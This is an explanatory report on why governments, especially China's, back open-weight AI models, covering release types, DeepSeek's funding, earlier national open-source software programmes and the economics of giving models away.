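# State-backed open AI models: why governments support them and what follows for safety

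## What counts as a state-sponsored open model?

An open AI model is one that its developer publishes so that anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and change it. Customers pay to use most of the best American models on the developers' servers, while Chinese companies increasingly give away models that come close to the American ones in ability. Governments in several countries now pay for such releases, encourage them or at least allow them. This raises the questions of why a government would want an expensive technology given away, even to its rivals, and how these releases affect safety when nobody can take a published model back.

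The label "state-sponsored" fits some of these models, but it is too strong for the most famous one, R1, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Explaining why requires defining a few terms.

### Weights, and what people do with them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very long list of numbers plus a fairly short program that uses them. The numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model responds to a given input. The developer sets them through training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, and a procedure adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. After trillions of these pieces, the model can write, translate and program.

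Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, has very different costs from training it. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, at around $200 million in 2026. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained model for free and pays only for inference.

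The hardware needed to run an open model depends on the model's size. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion, so both need powerful machines. Alibaba's Qwen3 family starts at 0.6 billion weights, and a model of roughly that size can run on a phone. These figures come from *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of the Chinese open-weight developers (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

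Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or skills. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. The result is a derivative, a model made by altering another developer's weights. In distillation, a developer instead trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that the weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities. This requires only the stronger model's answers, not its weights, so companies can attempt it on models that are not open. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

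A single model can be both a derivative and a distillation. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released a set of smaller models, which it made by training existing open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on R1's output. These smaller models run on much cheaper hardware than R1 does.

### From closed to open

Developers release AI models in several ways, which differ in what they let outsiders do, although people talk as if every model were either "open" or "closed."

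| Kind of release | What leaves the developer | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Closed, with hosted access | Answers, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Send requests, under the developer's rules and in its sight |
| Open-weight, restrictive licence | The weights | Run, study and alter the model privately, with some uses forbidden on paper |
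| Open-weight, permissive licence | The weights | The same, and also sell products built on the model and pass on altered copies |
| Open-source | The weights, the training code, and the training data or enough information about it | All of the above, and also study how the developer made the model and try to rebuild it |

Nearly all the models that matter here are open-weight, and few are open-source in the strict sense. Chinese policy documents still use the term "open source" throughout, as do many companies, although the companies usually keep their training data private. The difference matters most to someone who wants to know what went into a model. Weights let a researcher test how a model behaves and look inside it, but they do not let anyone reproduce the training from start to finish, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

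Licences have loosened as competition has grown. In 2024 Alibaba restricted two of its Qwen 2.5 models to research. A year later it released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both are standard software licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds one condition, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model.

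The restrictive licences may not have restrained users much. Meta's terms for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but some users allegedly ignored them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for intermediate forms of access, takes this as proof that legal terms give little practical security once the weights are public. An allegation is weak evidence for that claim, but a developer clearly cannot enforce a licence against users it does not know about.

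### What a developer gives up by publishing

When a customer sends a request to a hosted model, one filter may check the request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the customer. Other software monitors the account for signs of abuse, and the company can close the account if it finds any. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they require extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

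All of this machinery runs on the company's servers, so a person who downloads the weights gets none of it. The developer can publish its filters too, but, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. DeepSeek's risk policy, published on December 3, 2026, treats the release of weights and the hosted service as two separate channels, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The policy requires risk tests of every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to release, without the service's guardrails, because outsiders will be able to run it that way.

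Some safeguards are part of the weights themselves, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so one person can remove the refusals and share the resulting model with many others. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened with ordinary, harmless datasets.

The developer also loses the ability to respond to problems after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to withhold the weights of the most capable systems, notes that a company hosting a model can monitor usage, limit how many requests an account makes, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. If researchers discover a serious flaw, a host can fix it for every customer at once, but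 the publisher of an open-weight model can only post a corrected version and hope that users, whose identities it may not know, switch to it.

Above all, a company can open a closed model whenever it likes but cannot close an open one, because deleting the files from its own page leaves the copies on other people's disks. Tse and colleagues call this asymmetry a defining feature of the problem. The AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote their framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own models, so it is not the work of opponents of open release.

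The losses apply only to copies that others hold. Many people use an open-weight model through its developer's own app, where the filters and monitoring stay in place. DeepSeek's app, for example, became the most downloaded free app in the United States in January 2025. Even developers of closed models see only requests and answers, which often reveal little about what a customer finally does with the output.

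Not everyone sees the loss of control as a drawback. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines keeps its data in-house, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. For a government worried about depending on American companies, much of the appeal is that the model can't be recalled. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of downloadable models, which could equally be used to promote them or to warn against them: wider access, easier customisation, local use, no way to withdraw the model and no way to monitor it.

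### Five degrees of state involvement

Industrial policy is government action meant to change what a country's industries produce and how well they compete. It includes direct grants, cheap electricity, public purchasing, state investment funds and export rules. Applied to open models, it comes in at least five degrees of state involvement, from building the models to hindering their developers.

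1. The state builds the model. Singapore's national AI programme decided in 2025 to build its flagship language model, and even this national project starts from a foreign company's weights, those of Alibaba's Qwen3.
2. The state funds the developer. Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University and used to be called Zhipu, publishes the GLM models and counts state entities among its investors, next to Alibaba and Tencent.
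3. The state subsidises the inputs or the users. Qwen is the likeliest example, because Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider and three Chinese provinces have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, according to Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for a US congressional commission on China.
4. The state tolerates the release. DeepSeek's R1 belongs here as of January 2025.
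5. The state restricts the release. The nearest case is again GLM: the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators had consulted Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance about whether foreigners should go on downloading the weights of Chinese models freely.

Some of these placements are firmer than others. Qwen's is less firm because cheap power lowers the cost of everything in a data centre, and nothing ties a particular discount to Qwen. Consulting on restrictions is also far from imposing them. GLM appears twice because one part of a government can invest in a company while another considers limiting what it may give away. A company's models can also move from one degree to another over time, as DeepSeek's have.

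Calling a model "state-sponsored" implies both that the state helped create it and that the state wanted it published. These claims need separate evidence. Z.ai's investors are evidence for the first claim about GLM, but weak evidence for the second, because an investment fund can back a company for its revenue or talent without having a view on its licences. For the label to fit fully, the state should have provided money or instructions before the release, and these should be linked to the decision to publish.

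### DeepSeek as the test case

R1 fails on both counts, as far as anyone has shown. DeepSeek came out of a private hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its work. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that it succeeded with "limited — if any — direct state support", and Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the party-state had a part in the breakthrough. Neither group can rule out quiet help, such as a local tax break, but DeepSeek's financing gives their judgement some independent support. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company took its first outside funding only in June 2026, about seventeen months after R1, so it had no state shareholder before then.

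Officials took an interest in DeepSeek after it had already begun to attract attention. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, became well known among AI developers, and Premier Li Qiang then invited the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. Official attention also reportedly brought travel restrictions for some of the company's executives.

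In July 2026, company records showed that the national AI industry fund held about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). A second round later that year raised nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. The investors included two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to the records behind Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile contributed about 7.7% of the round, which gives it roughly 1.3% of DeepSeek, because the vehicle that holds the new investors' shares owns 17.3% of the company.

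A writer in late 2026 can truthfully call DeepSeek state-backed, but a reader can easily conclude, wrongly, that the state was behind R1. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026), published ten days after the report of the national fund's stake, names DeepSeek among the companies in which the Chinese state has invested. It also reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. If nearly all the available money has some connection to the state, then state investment in a company is weak evidence that officials singled it out, and weaker evidence still that they wanted its models given away.

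The label is easier to defend if sponsorship is defined more broadly. Luong describes China's approach as "state-directed open AI" and points to years of official support for open development, but does not decide whether the approach reflects a real preference or an adaptation to the shortage of advanced chips. Meinhardt and colleagues also credit the state with educating engineers, paying for research and helping to build computing centres. All of that surely helped DeepSeek. But by that standard almost any technology company in a country with good public universities is state-sponsored, and the term no longer distinguishes R1 from Singapore's national model.

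The small shareholdings could also make Beijing's influence look weaker than it is. Beijing does not need to own 1.3% of DeepSeek, or any of it, to affect what the company publishes. It can invite the founder to a symposium, keep executives from travelling or change the export rules. A hedge fund's private project is as exposed to those measures as a state laboratory is.

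## What did earlier national open-source programmes achieve?

Governments began to back open-source software around 2000, mostly to spend less on Microsoft's products and to depend less on a foreign supplier. Software is open source when its licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute its code. Governments usually chose Linux, a free operating system, as an alternative to Windows. They now back open AI models for many of the same reasons. The software programmes are old enough to judge, and most fell well short of their goals.

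### China's operating systems

The Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences created Red Flag Linux in 1999 as a Chinese replacement for Windows, and state investors backed the company that sold it. Red Flag Linux ran few of the programs people wanted, and pirated copies of Windows cost so little in China that a free system had no price advantage. The company ran out of money and closed in February 2014.

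The military's National University of Defense Technology began developing Kylin in 2001. It did not become popular with ordinary users either, but government offices and state companies kept ordering it. A state-owned electronics group now controls the firm that sells it.

OpenHarmony began because the phone maker Huawei needed its own operating system. In May 2019 the US government restricted exports to Huawei, and the company lost Google's apps on its new phones. Huawei gave the system's basic code to the OpenAtom Foundation, which Chinese technology companies had set up in 2020 under the industry ministry's supervision. Huawei kept paying engineers to develop the code, and Chinese app makers rewrote their apps for the system because they wanted to reach Huawei's customers. By late 2024 Huawei was selling phones that no longer ran Android apps.

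The ministry also chose Gitee, a Chinese site for storing and sharing code, to lead work on a national alternative to the American site GitHub. In May 2022 Gitee started checking projects by hand before making them public, which can slow down a site meant for quick sharing.

### Munich and Brazil

Munich's city council voted on June 16, 2004 to move its desktop computers to open-source software. A consultancy had first compared the options for feasibility, cost and quality, according to Interoperable Europe, the European Commission's portal on public-sector software. The city knew from the start that the main difficulty would be getting its software suppliers to cooperate and having programmers rework many of its applications.

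Munich's LiMux project moved 15,000 PCs to Linux and cost over €30 million, according to Neowin's *Munich authorities considering a return to Windows after a decade on Linux*. Silicon UK reports that the rollout ended in 2013. Christian Ude, the mayor at the time, said in 2012 that the city had saved more than €4 million on licences, while Linux Today's *City of Munich Is Ditching Linux and Moves Back to Windows* puts the saving above €10 million. To judge whether LiMux paid for itself, we would also need to know what the city would have spent on Windows in the same years, including upgrades and support.

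Ude's successor, Dieter Reiter, came from the same party but preferred Microsoft. He commissioned a study from consultants who included Accenture, a Microsoft partner, and in late 2017 the council voted to return to Windows. Under the plan, 29,000 Windows 10 desktops would cost €49.3 million. On these rough figures, leaving Windows cost about €2,000 a machine, and returning would cost about €1,700.

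People still disagree about the reason. CIO Dive reports that supporters of the return complained about running two operating systems side by side, because the city had never moved all its machines off Windows. Linux Magazine's *Munich Plans to Ditch Linux and Go Back to Windows* stresses Microsoft's lobbying and its new headquarters in the city, an explanation the magazine's readers would probably favour. Both explanations can be true. The unfinished migration gave the new mayor a practical complaint, and he was also willing to act on Microsoft's lobbying.

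In Brazil, President Lula's government, which took office in 2003, told federal agencies to prefer free software. In 2016, after Congress removed Lula's successor, the new government began arranging to buy Microsoft licences again.

### France's 2012 circular

On September 19, 2012, the French prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, sent ministers a circular on free software, the French administration's usual term for open source. The free-software association April published an English version in *About the “Ayrault Memorandum” and this translation* (2013). Ayrault's main concern was cost. State spending on software had risen from €241 million in 2008 to €308 million in 2011, and the finance ministries reported cutting the cost of one old application by more than 90% by switching to a free tool.

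In the guidelines, the experts expected ministries to spend money on free software. They advised ministries to share support contracts, settle on a common set of programs, and put 5–10% of the licence fees they saved into improving those programs. They also named cases where open development works badly, such as large systems that cannot be split into modules and software that only a few organisations need.

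The most detailed measurement of any of these programmes comes from Nagle (2019), *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, which used GitHub records to estimate how the circular affected French programmers and the French economy. The basic unit is the commit, a saved change to a project's code that is often only a few lines long. Nagle collected about 62 million commits made from January 2009 to September 2016 by people in 22 countries that belong to both the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. The data exclude the roughly half of GitHub users who don't give a location.

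The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in France after the circular with the change over the same period in 20 other countries. The equation is:

Y = β₁·Treated + β₂·Post + β₃·(Treated × Post) + γ·Z + ε

Y is the outcome in one country in one month, such as its number of commits. Treated is 1 for France and 0 for the others, and Post is 1 from October 2012 onwards. Z covers other differences between countries, including population, income, government spending, education and internet access, and ε is the error. The first two terms account for France's usual difference from the other countries and the change common to all of them. β₃ measures the extra change in France, which Nagle interprets as the effect of the circular.

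The extra work came to at least 49,659 commits a month, or nearly 600,000 a year. On an average day, about 400 more French people contributed than the comparison predicted, and each month between 67 and 245 people contributed for the first time. Commits rose at about the same rate inside and outside working hours, so both hobbyists and paid employees were writing more. Nagle estimated the value of the work by counting each commit as one line of code and applying a standard model of programming effort. By that estimate, replacing a month's extra commits would take one programmer 215 months and cost $1.66 million at American salaries, or nearly $20 million for a year's commits.

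Nagle ran two checks. The first compared France with a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of other countries that closely matched it before the circular, with 20,659 commits a month against France's 20,656. After the circular, the real France had more commits than the synthetic one in most months. The second check used Italy, where officials largely ignored a very similar law passed in August 2012. Italian commits did not measurably rise.

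Since anyone in the world can use the extra code, Nagle also looked for gains that stayed in France:

| Outcome | Estimated change per year | Estimate behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using open-source software | 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points more | 0.001 to 0.009 points per 1,000 extra commits |
| New IT start-ups | 23 to 42 more (9–18%) | One for every 21 to 38 new contributors |
| People in IT jobs | 42,384 to 90,066 more (6.6–14%) | 48 to 102 jobs for each new contributor |
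| Software patents sought in the US | 14 to 42 fewer (5–16%) | One fewer for every 21 to 62 new contributors |

Nagle regards the fall in patents as possibly good for France, because some economists think software patents slow down later inventors.

### How far to trust the French result

The evidence for these second-round effects is much weaker than the evidence for the rise in commits. Nagle concedes that the jobs figures "may seem very high" and replies that GitHub captures only some of the people who started contributing. It is still hard to believe that a circular about office software added at least 42,000 IT jobs a year to a workforce of 642,000. For firms, Nagle's direct comparison of France with the other countries showed no significant rise in the use of open-source software, and the estimate was slightly negative. The gain in the table appears only when the effect is calculated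 through the number of commits. *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (Nagle and Greenstein, 2020) gives the start-up result some outside support. It found across many countries that 1% more commits led to 0.1–0.5% more new technology ventures.

The main result has weaknesses too. GitHub was growing fast everywhere and France was already one of its larger contributors, so in absolute numbers France would probably have pulled away from the average country even without the circular. Comparing France with the synthetic France addresses this problem fairly well, but it can't separate the circular's effects from those of other changes in France at the same time. In 2013, a large free programming school, 42, opened in Paris and the government launched its start-up campaign, La French Tech. Both could have produced new GitHub users, companies and IT jobs, and Italy had neither.

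Nagle describes the circular as a requirement to favour open source that created a sudden demand for it. But Ayrault had asked only that ministries consider free software "on equal footing" with the alternatives. When the MP Isabelle Attard asked about the circular in the Assemblée nationale, the government denied that it was meant to make ministries use more free software, in its replies to *Question écrite n° 27662* (August 2013) and *Question écrite n° 57073* (January 2016). Publicity alone may have drawn programmers in. Nagle did not measure what ministries bought, so he assumes that the circular increased government demand. The rise in French contributions looks real, but how much of it the circular caused remains uncertain.

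### What French ministries use now

Fourteen years later, most of the French state still depends on American software. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found Microsoft products in all 16 public bodies it tabulated, and Oracle's databases or VMware's server software in most of them. The education ministry told the inquiry that it could not replace Oracle within three years, and that its attempts to adapt existing applications had sometimes made them unstable. Chatelain puts spending on software from non-European suppliers at €1.5 billion a year, of which €1 billion could go to substitutes that already exist.

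The main exception is France's gendarmerie, a military police force. In sworn testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 39* (2026), General Marc Boget said that only 1,054 of its 80,000 PCs still ran Windows and that it had avoided €534 million in spending since 2004. The savings figure is the gendarmerie's own and includes its phones. The change took three years, and Boget admitted it was perhaps a little brusque. As a military force, the gendarmerie could order its members to learn a new word processor in a way that Munich's council could not.

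The tax authority moved more slowly. Tomasz Blanc, who runs its computer systems, told the same hearing that its free office suite costs almost nothing, while a commercial one would cost about €10 million a year. The authority spent €1.5 million improving Samba, a free program for sharing files, and avoided millions in annual fees. Its desktops still run Windows because, ten years ago, some of its own tools worked only on that system.

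Both organisations started long before Ayrault's circular. The gendarmerie turned to Linux in the early 2000s, and the tax authority arranged paid support for free software in 2005 and gave free software priority in new projects from 2010. The circular largely described what the best-run parts of the state already did, and it did not bring the rest up to that level.

Progress has been uneven even within the education ministry, which is struggling to leave Oracle but runs a free file-sharing system with 300,000 active users, according to another hearing at the Assemblée nationale. France is now trying again. In April, DINUM, the state's digital agency, announced in *Souveraineté numérique* (2026) that it would leave Windows and that every ministry had to write a plan by the autumn for reducing its dependence on non-European suppliers. The Next Web's headline, *France orders all government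 ministries to ditch Windows for Linux*, overstates this considerably, since ministries were only required to write plans.

### Why a few programmes lasted

The availability of applications people needed for their work affected the outcomes more than cost did, since the software was free in every case. Red Flag lacked these applications, and Munich never converted all of its own. The tax authority has spent a decade replacing tools that needed Windows, so it is only now studying a move to Linux. Huawei could attract app makers because millions of people bought its phones.

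The software also has to be maintained after launch. The tax authority employs 5,000 IT staff and pays French companies to fix bugs in programs that no vendor supports. The gendarmerie retains its engineers by letting them alternate between technical posts and police work. These costs recur every year, which makes the programmes vulnerable to a change of leadership. Munich and Brazil both reversed their policies under new leaders, while the gendarmerie kept the same policy for twenty years and Kylin kept its government customers.

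OpenHarmony was the best protected against political change, because Huawei could not sell its phones without an operating system and would have paid for one whatever the ministry did. Red Flag's developer had no comparable business to protect. These cases are few and uneven, and Huawei is unusually rich, but the contrast matters for AI because private firms also do most of the development there.

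### Open code and open weights

When a user finds a fault in open-source software, a programmer can find the lines responsible, correct them and send the correction, called a patch, to the project. The maintainers read it and add it to the version everybody uses. Linux is made up of an enormous number of patches, and 600,000 small French contributions a year could add up to something valuable in the same way.

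Model weights don't improve through outside corrections as open-source software does. No one can read through a trillion numbers, find the few that cause a wrong answer and send in a correction. Users can fine-tune a model, and Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, but most of those changes stay in the derivatives. Engineers can sometimes blend the weights of related versions, with unpredictable results. Alibaba trains the next version of Qwen itself, on its own machines.

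Developers do share methods. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising techniques for open models that the leading laboratories now use as standard, including a design that activates only part of a model for each piece of text. A published technique can improve everyone's next model, much as a patch improves everyone's software, but each developer has to pay for a new training run to benefit from it.

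Frontier open models also require far more money than open-source code. Nagle valued a whole country's extra contributions at $20 million a year, a tenth of what Kotasthane and colleagues estimate it costs to train one frontier open-weight model. A hobbyist can write a useful patch in an evening but cannot train a frontier model. A government can get some more open-source code from volunteers by changing its purchasing rules. For open models, it needs an organisation that will pay for the computing power to train each version. A firm may do so because free models increase demand for something else it sells.

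Open models also give users less control than open-source software does. Boget wants the gendarmerie to control its source code so that nobody outside can disable its systems or hide something in them. Nobody outside can disable a downloaded model either, but engineers cannot search its weights for something hidden as they would search code. If a software project's owners take it in a bad direction, users can also fork it, which means copying the code and continuing development without the owners. Users of an abandoned model can keep running and fine-tuning it, but training a true successor would cost them about as much as the original cost its developer.

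In one respect, though, models are easier to adopt than operating systems. Munich had to rework its applications, but most programs that use a language model send it text and get text back, so replacing the model can be a fairly small job. Blanc's tax authority runs open language models on its own chips and designed the system so that it could change models easily. The obstacle that defeated Red Flag is therefore much lower for an open model. But users can also switch to a better model easily, so a model's popularity is less secure than Microsoft's hold on the office desktop.

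The software programmes also had a narrower purpose. LiMux was for Munich's offices and Red Flag was supposed to replace Windows in China, so their backers had no great need for foreign users. Nagle even treats foreign use as a drawback, because a country that pays for open code cannot keep the benefits at home. Luong, by contrast, describes China's open models as part of a worldwide contest for users, in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models and gives them a say in technical standards. On this view, foreign adoption is one of the main benefits a government hopes to get from backing an open model.

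## How can giving a model away pay?

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can charge very little for the model, because anyone can get a copy elsewhere. It can still profit if the free model leads customers to buy something else from it, such as computing power. Economists studied such links between products long before software existed, and their results show fairly precisely who gains from a free model and when a government might have a reason to pay for one.

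### Complements

Two products are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When petrol gets cheaper, more people want cars. A language model and the computers that run it are also complements, so a company that rents out computers benefits when models are cheap.

The programmer Joel Spolsky applied this idea to software in his blog post *Strategy Letter V* (2002). He argued that companies try to turn the complements of their products into commodities, goods that many competitors sell in indistinguishable versions, so that the price falls close to the cost. When Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM for the first PCs, it kept the right to license it to other manufacturers, who copied IBM's machine and competed on price. As PCs became cheaper, more people bought them, and Microsoft sold more copies of its system. IBM later paid programmers to write free business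 software because it was becoming a consulting company, and its consultants had more work when the software cost nothing.

The strategy works only if the company still sells something that customers can't easily get from a competitor. Sun Microsystems made its money selling computers, and it supported free software, which should have helped those sales. But it also promoted Java, a system that let the same program run on any manufacturer's machine, so customers had less reason to pay extra for Sun's.

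### A worked example

The French mathematician Augustin Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), imagined that copper and zinc were used only to make brass, and that one monopolist owned all the copper and another all the zinc. Cournot proved that brass would then cost more than if a single owner sold both metals. When the copper owner raises the price of copper, people buy less brass, so the zinc owner loses sales too. Each owner ignores the other's lost sales when setting a price, so both charge more than they should, and both would earn more if they both charged less.

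The same thing can happen with a model and a cloud service. Suppose that one developer sells a closed model, one company sells the cloud computing it runs on, and customers need one unit of each. Neither seller has running costs, and the number of units customers buy is:

Q = 12 − p(model) − p(cloud)

The cloud seller earns p(cloud) × Q. For any given model price, it earns most by charging (12 − p(model)) / 2. The developer's best price is likewise (12 − p(cloud)) / 2. Both sellers are charging their best price only when each charges 4. Customers then pay 8 in total and buy 4 units, and each seller earns 16. Users also gain, because most of them would have paid more than 8. This gain, called users' surplus, is ½ × 4 × (12 − 8) = 8.

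Now suppose somebody publishes an equally good model for free. The closed developer can no longer charge anything, and the cloud seller's best price rises to 6.

| | Model price | Cloud price | Units sold | Developer earns | Cloud seller earns | Users' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Equally good free model | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 18 |

The cloud seller would pay up to 20 for a free model to exist, because that is what it gains from one. Users gain 10 and the closed developer loses 16. The gains exceed the losses by 14, before subtracting the cost of training the free model.

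A merger would have the same effect on customers, since a single owner of the model and the cloud would also charge 6 in total and earn 36. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* traces this result to Cournot and to the American engineer Charles Ellet (Linnemer, 2022). Ellet calculated in 1839 that dividing a canal or railway line between two companies would raise the toll by a third, the same increase as in the example above, from 6 to 8. The online essay *Laws of Tech* describes making a complement cheap as an alternative to owning it. In the example, this is also more profitable for the cloud seller than a merger. The developer would not sell its business for less than 16, so buying it would leave the cloud seller at most 4 better off. If training a free rival costs 8, the cloud seller ends up 12 better off.

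The gain is larger if the developer sets its price first and the cloud seller responds. Linnemer shows that when demand falls in a straight line as price rises, as it does here, customers pay more than they would if both sellers set their prices at the same time. The developer would charge 6 and the cloud seller 3, so the cloud seller would earn only 9, and a free model would be worth 27 to it.

### Which companies release their models

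In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) give two conditions for a company to profit from releasing its own code. The release has to raise the company's profit on a complement, and the increase has to exceed what the company could have earned by selling the code. A company that is too small or too far behind to sell much can easily meet the second condition. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, made a similar point in a 2024 interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues, a year before Moonshot published Kimi K2. He said that open-sourcing a leading model would probably be irrational, and that "it's the laggards who might do that instead."

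In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) checked this against data on major model releases. When a new model scored 10 points higher than the best open model on a 100-point test, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. Big technology companies, which have many other products to sell, were about 20% more likely to open a model than other for-profit firms. Both results fit Lerner and Tirole's conditions, but they are correlations and predate the wave of Chinese releases that followed R1.

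### Why a state might pay

In the example, the cloud seller collected the whole gain of 20. Suppose instead that the company thinking of publishing a model owns only a quarter of the cloud business, and other companies in the same country own the rest. Its share of the gain is 5, so if training the model costs 8, it would lose 3 and will not publish. A subsidy of more than 3 would make publishing worthwhile for the company. The country would come out 12 ahead, because its cloud companies together would gain 20, training would cost 8, and the subsidy would only move money from taxpayers to one of those companies.

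Lerner and Tirole expected this problem with open-source software. They argued that companies would put limited money into it unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium, because each company could benefit from what the others paid for. A government can take the place of the consortium by taxing all the beneficiaries and funding the model's release.

How much the country gains also depends on where the closed developer and the users are. A government adding up the effects on its own country leaves out the losses of foreign developers. With the cloud business entirely at home, the sums are:

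| | Users abroad | Users at home |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developer abroad | 20 − 8 = 12 | 20 + 10 − 8 = 22 |
| Closed developer at home | 20 − 16 − 8 = −4 | 20 + 10 − 16 − 8 = 6 |

A country whose companies sell the leading closed models has the least to gain from a free one, and could even lose. The United States is roughly in this position, although it also has Nvidia and the largest cloud companies, which could benefit. China has big cloud companies and, so far, much less closed-model revenue abroad to protect. Going by the table, Beijing therefore has a commercial reason to favor open models, apart from any interest in prestige or influence.

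The table covers only one round of models. If the closed developer needed the 16 to pay for its next model, users may lose later what they gain now. *The Economics of Technology Sharing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) reviewed economists' work on public support for open-source software and reported that most analyses found an ambiguous effect on welfare, partly because free products reach more people but reduce the profits that pay for new ones.

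The effect of a subsidy also depends on what the state subsidises. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that chooses both its fee and how open to be, a company that builds an application on the model, and a rival developer that arrives later. The application company gets better at using the first model with practice, which makes it reluctant to switch. A developer that expects to keep this customer may charge a low fee at first to encourage practice. If the government then subsidises each use, usage rises, which gives the developer more reason to charge a high fee. In some cases the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy and becomes less open, so the application company pays more than before. In other cases a small subsidy leads the developer to open fully, and both developers, the application company and its users all gain.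 A government that wants open weights would be safer paying for their publication than for their use.

### Where the gains can go instead

The licences of models such as R1 and Qwen3 let any cloud company host them and charge for it, so Amazon and Microsoft can earn money from a model that a Chinese company paid to train. In the example, if domestic companies have only a quarter of the cloud business, the country's cloud gain is 5, while the model costs 8. The subsidy then loses money unless enough of the users are also at home. If all the users are abroad, the country needs to keep at least 40% of the cloud gain to break even.

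Competition between cloud companies could do more damage. If several of them offered the same model on equally good terms, they would undercut each other until the price was close to the running cost, which is zero in the example. Customers would buy 12 units and have a surplus of 72, while the cloud companies would earn nothing from the model, and the one that gave it away would have repeated Sun's mistake. Real clouds differ in price, reliability, location and the other services they sell, so they keep some profit, but a free model that runs equally well on all of them doesn't help protect that profit.

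Closed developers can also keep their models better than the free one. Suppose every customer values the closed model at 2 more per unit than the free one. The developer can then charge 2 and keep all its customers, and the cloud seller's best price is 5, at which customers buy 5 units. The developer earns 10, down from 16, while the cloud seller earns 25, up from 16. The cloud seller now gains only 9 from the free model, barely more than the 8 it cost to train. If the closed model is worth 4 more, the developer can still charge 4, and the free model changes nothing.

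A free model can lower the price of paid models even when nobody uses it. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Michele Catasta, the president of the software company Replit, welcomed Chinese open models partly for the "price pressure" they apply. But Kotasthane and colleagues judged in August 2026 that American laboratories still had meaningful pricing power and that businesses were paying a premium for their newest models. An open model therefore has to stay close to the frontier to be worth much to a company that sells a complementary product, which means paying for new training runs repeatedly.

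### Alibaba

Alibaba is the closest match to the cloud seller in the example. It publishes Qwen and, as Xu and colleagues note, charges companies for hosting and running the same models on its cloud. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in remarks that Kotasthane and colleagues quote that Alibaba benefits from open source because it increases demand for AI, and with it the need for training and inference. He distinguished companies like Alibaba and Google, which sell everything from cloud computing to applications, from companies that only develop models and struggle to make money from open source. DeepSeek and Moonshot are closer to the second group, so they need other reasons to publish their models.

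Alibaba's cloud business is growing. Its revenue rose 34% in the quarter to September 2025. It rose 45% in the quarter to June 2026, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba’s Full-Stack AI Accelerates Monetization with 22-Quarter-High Cloud Growth* (2026), and 53% in the quarter to September 2026, to 61 billion yuan (about $9 billion), according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). Cheng's *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026), in the Beijing News, reports that AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan of that and that the division's operating margin was 14.5%.

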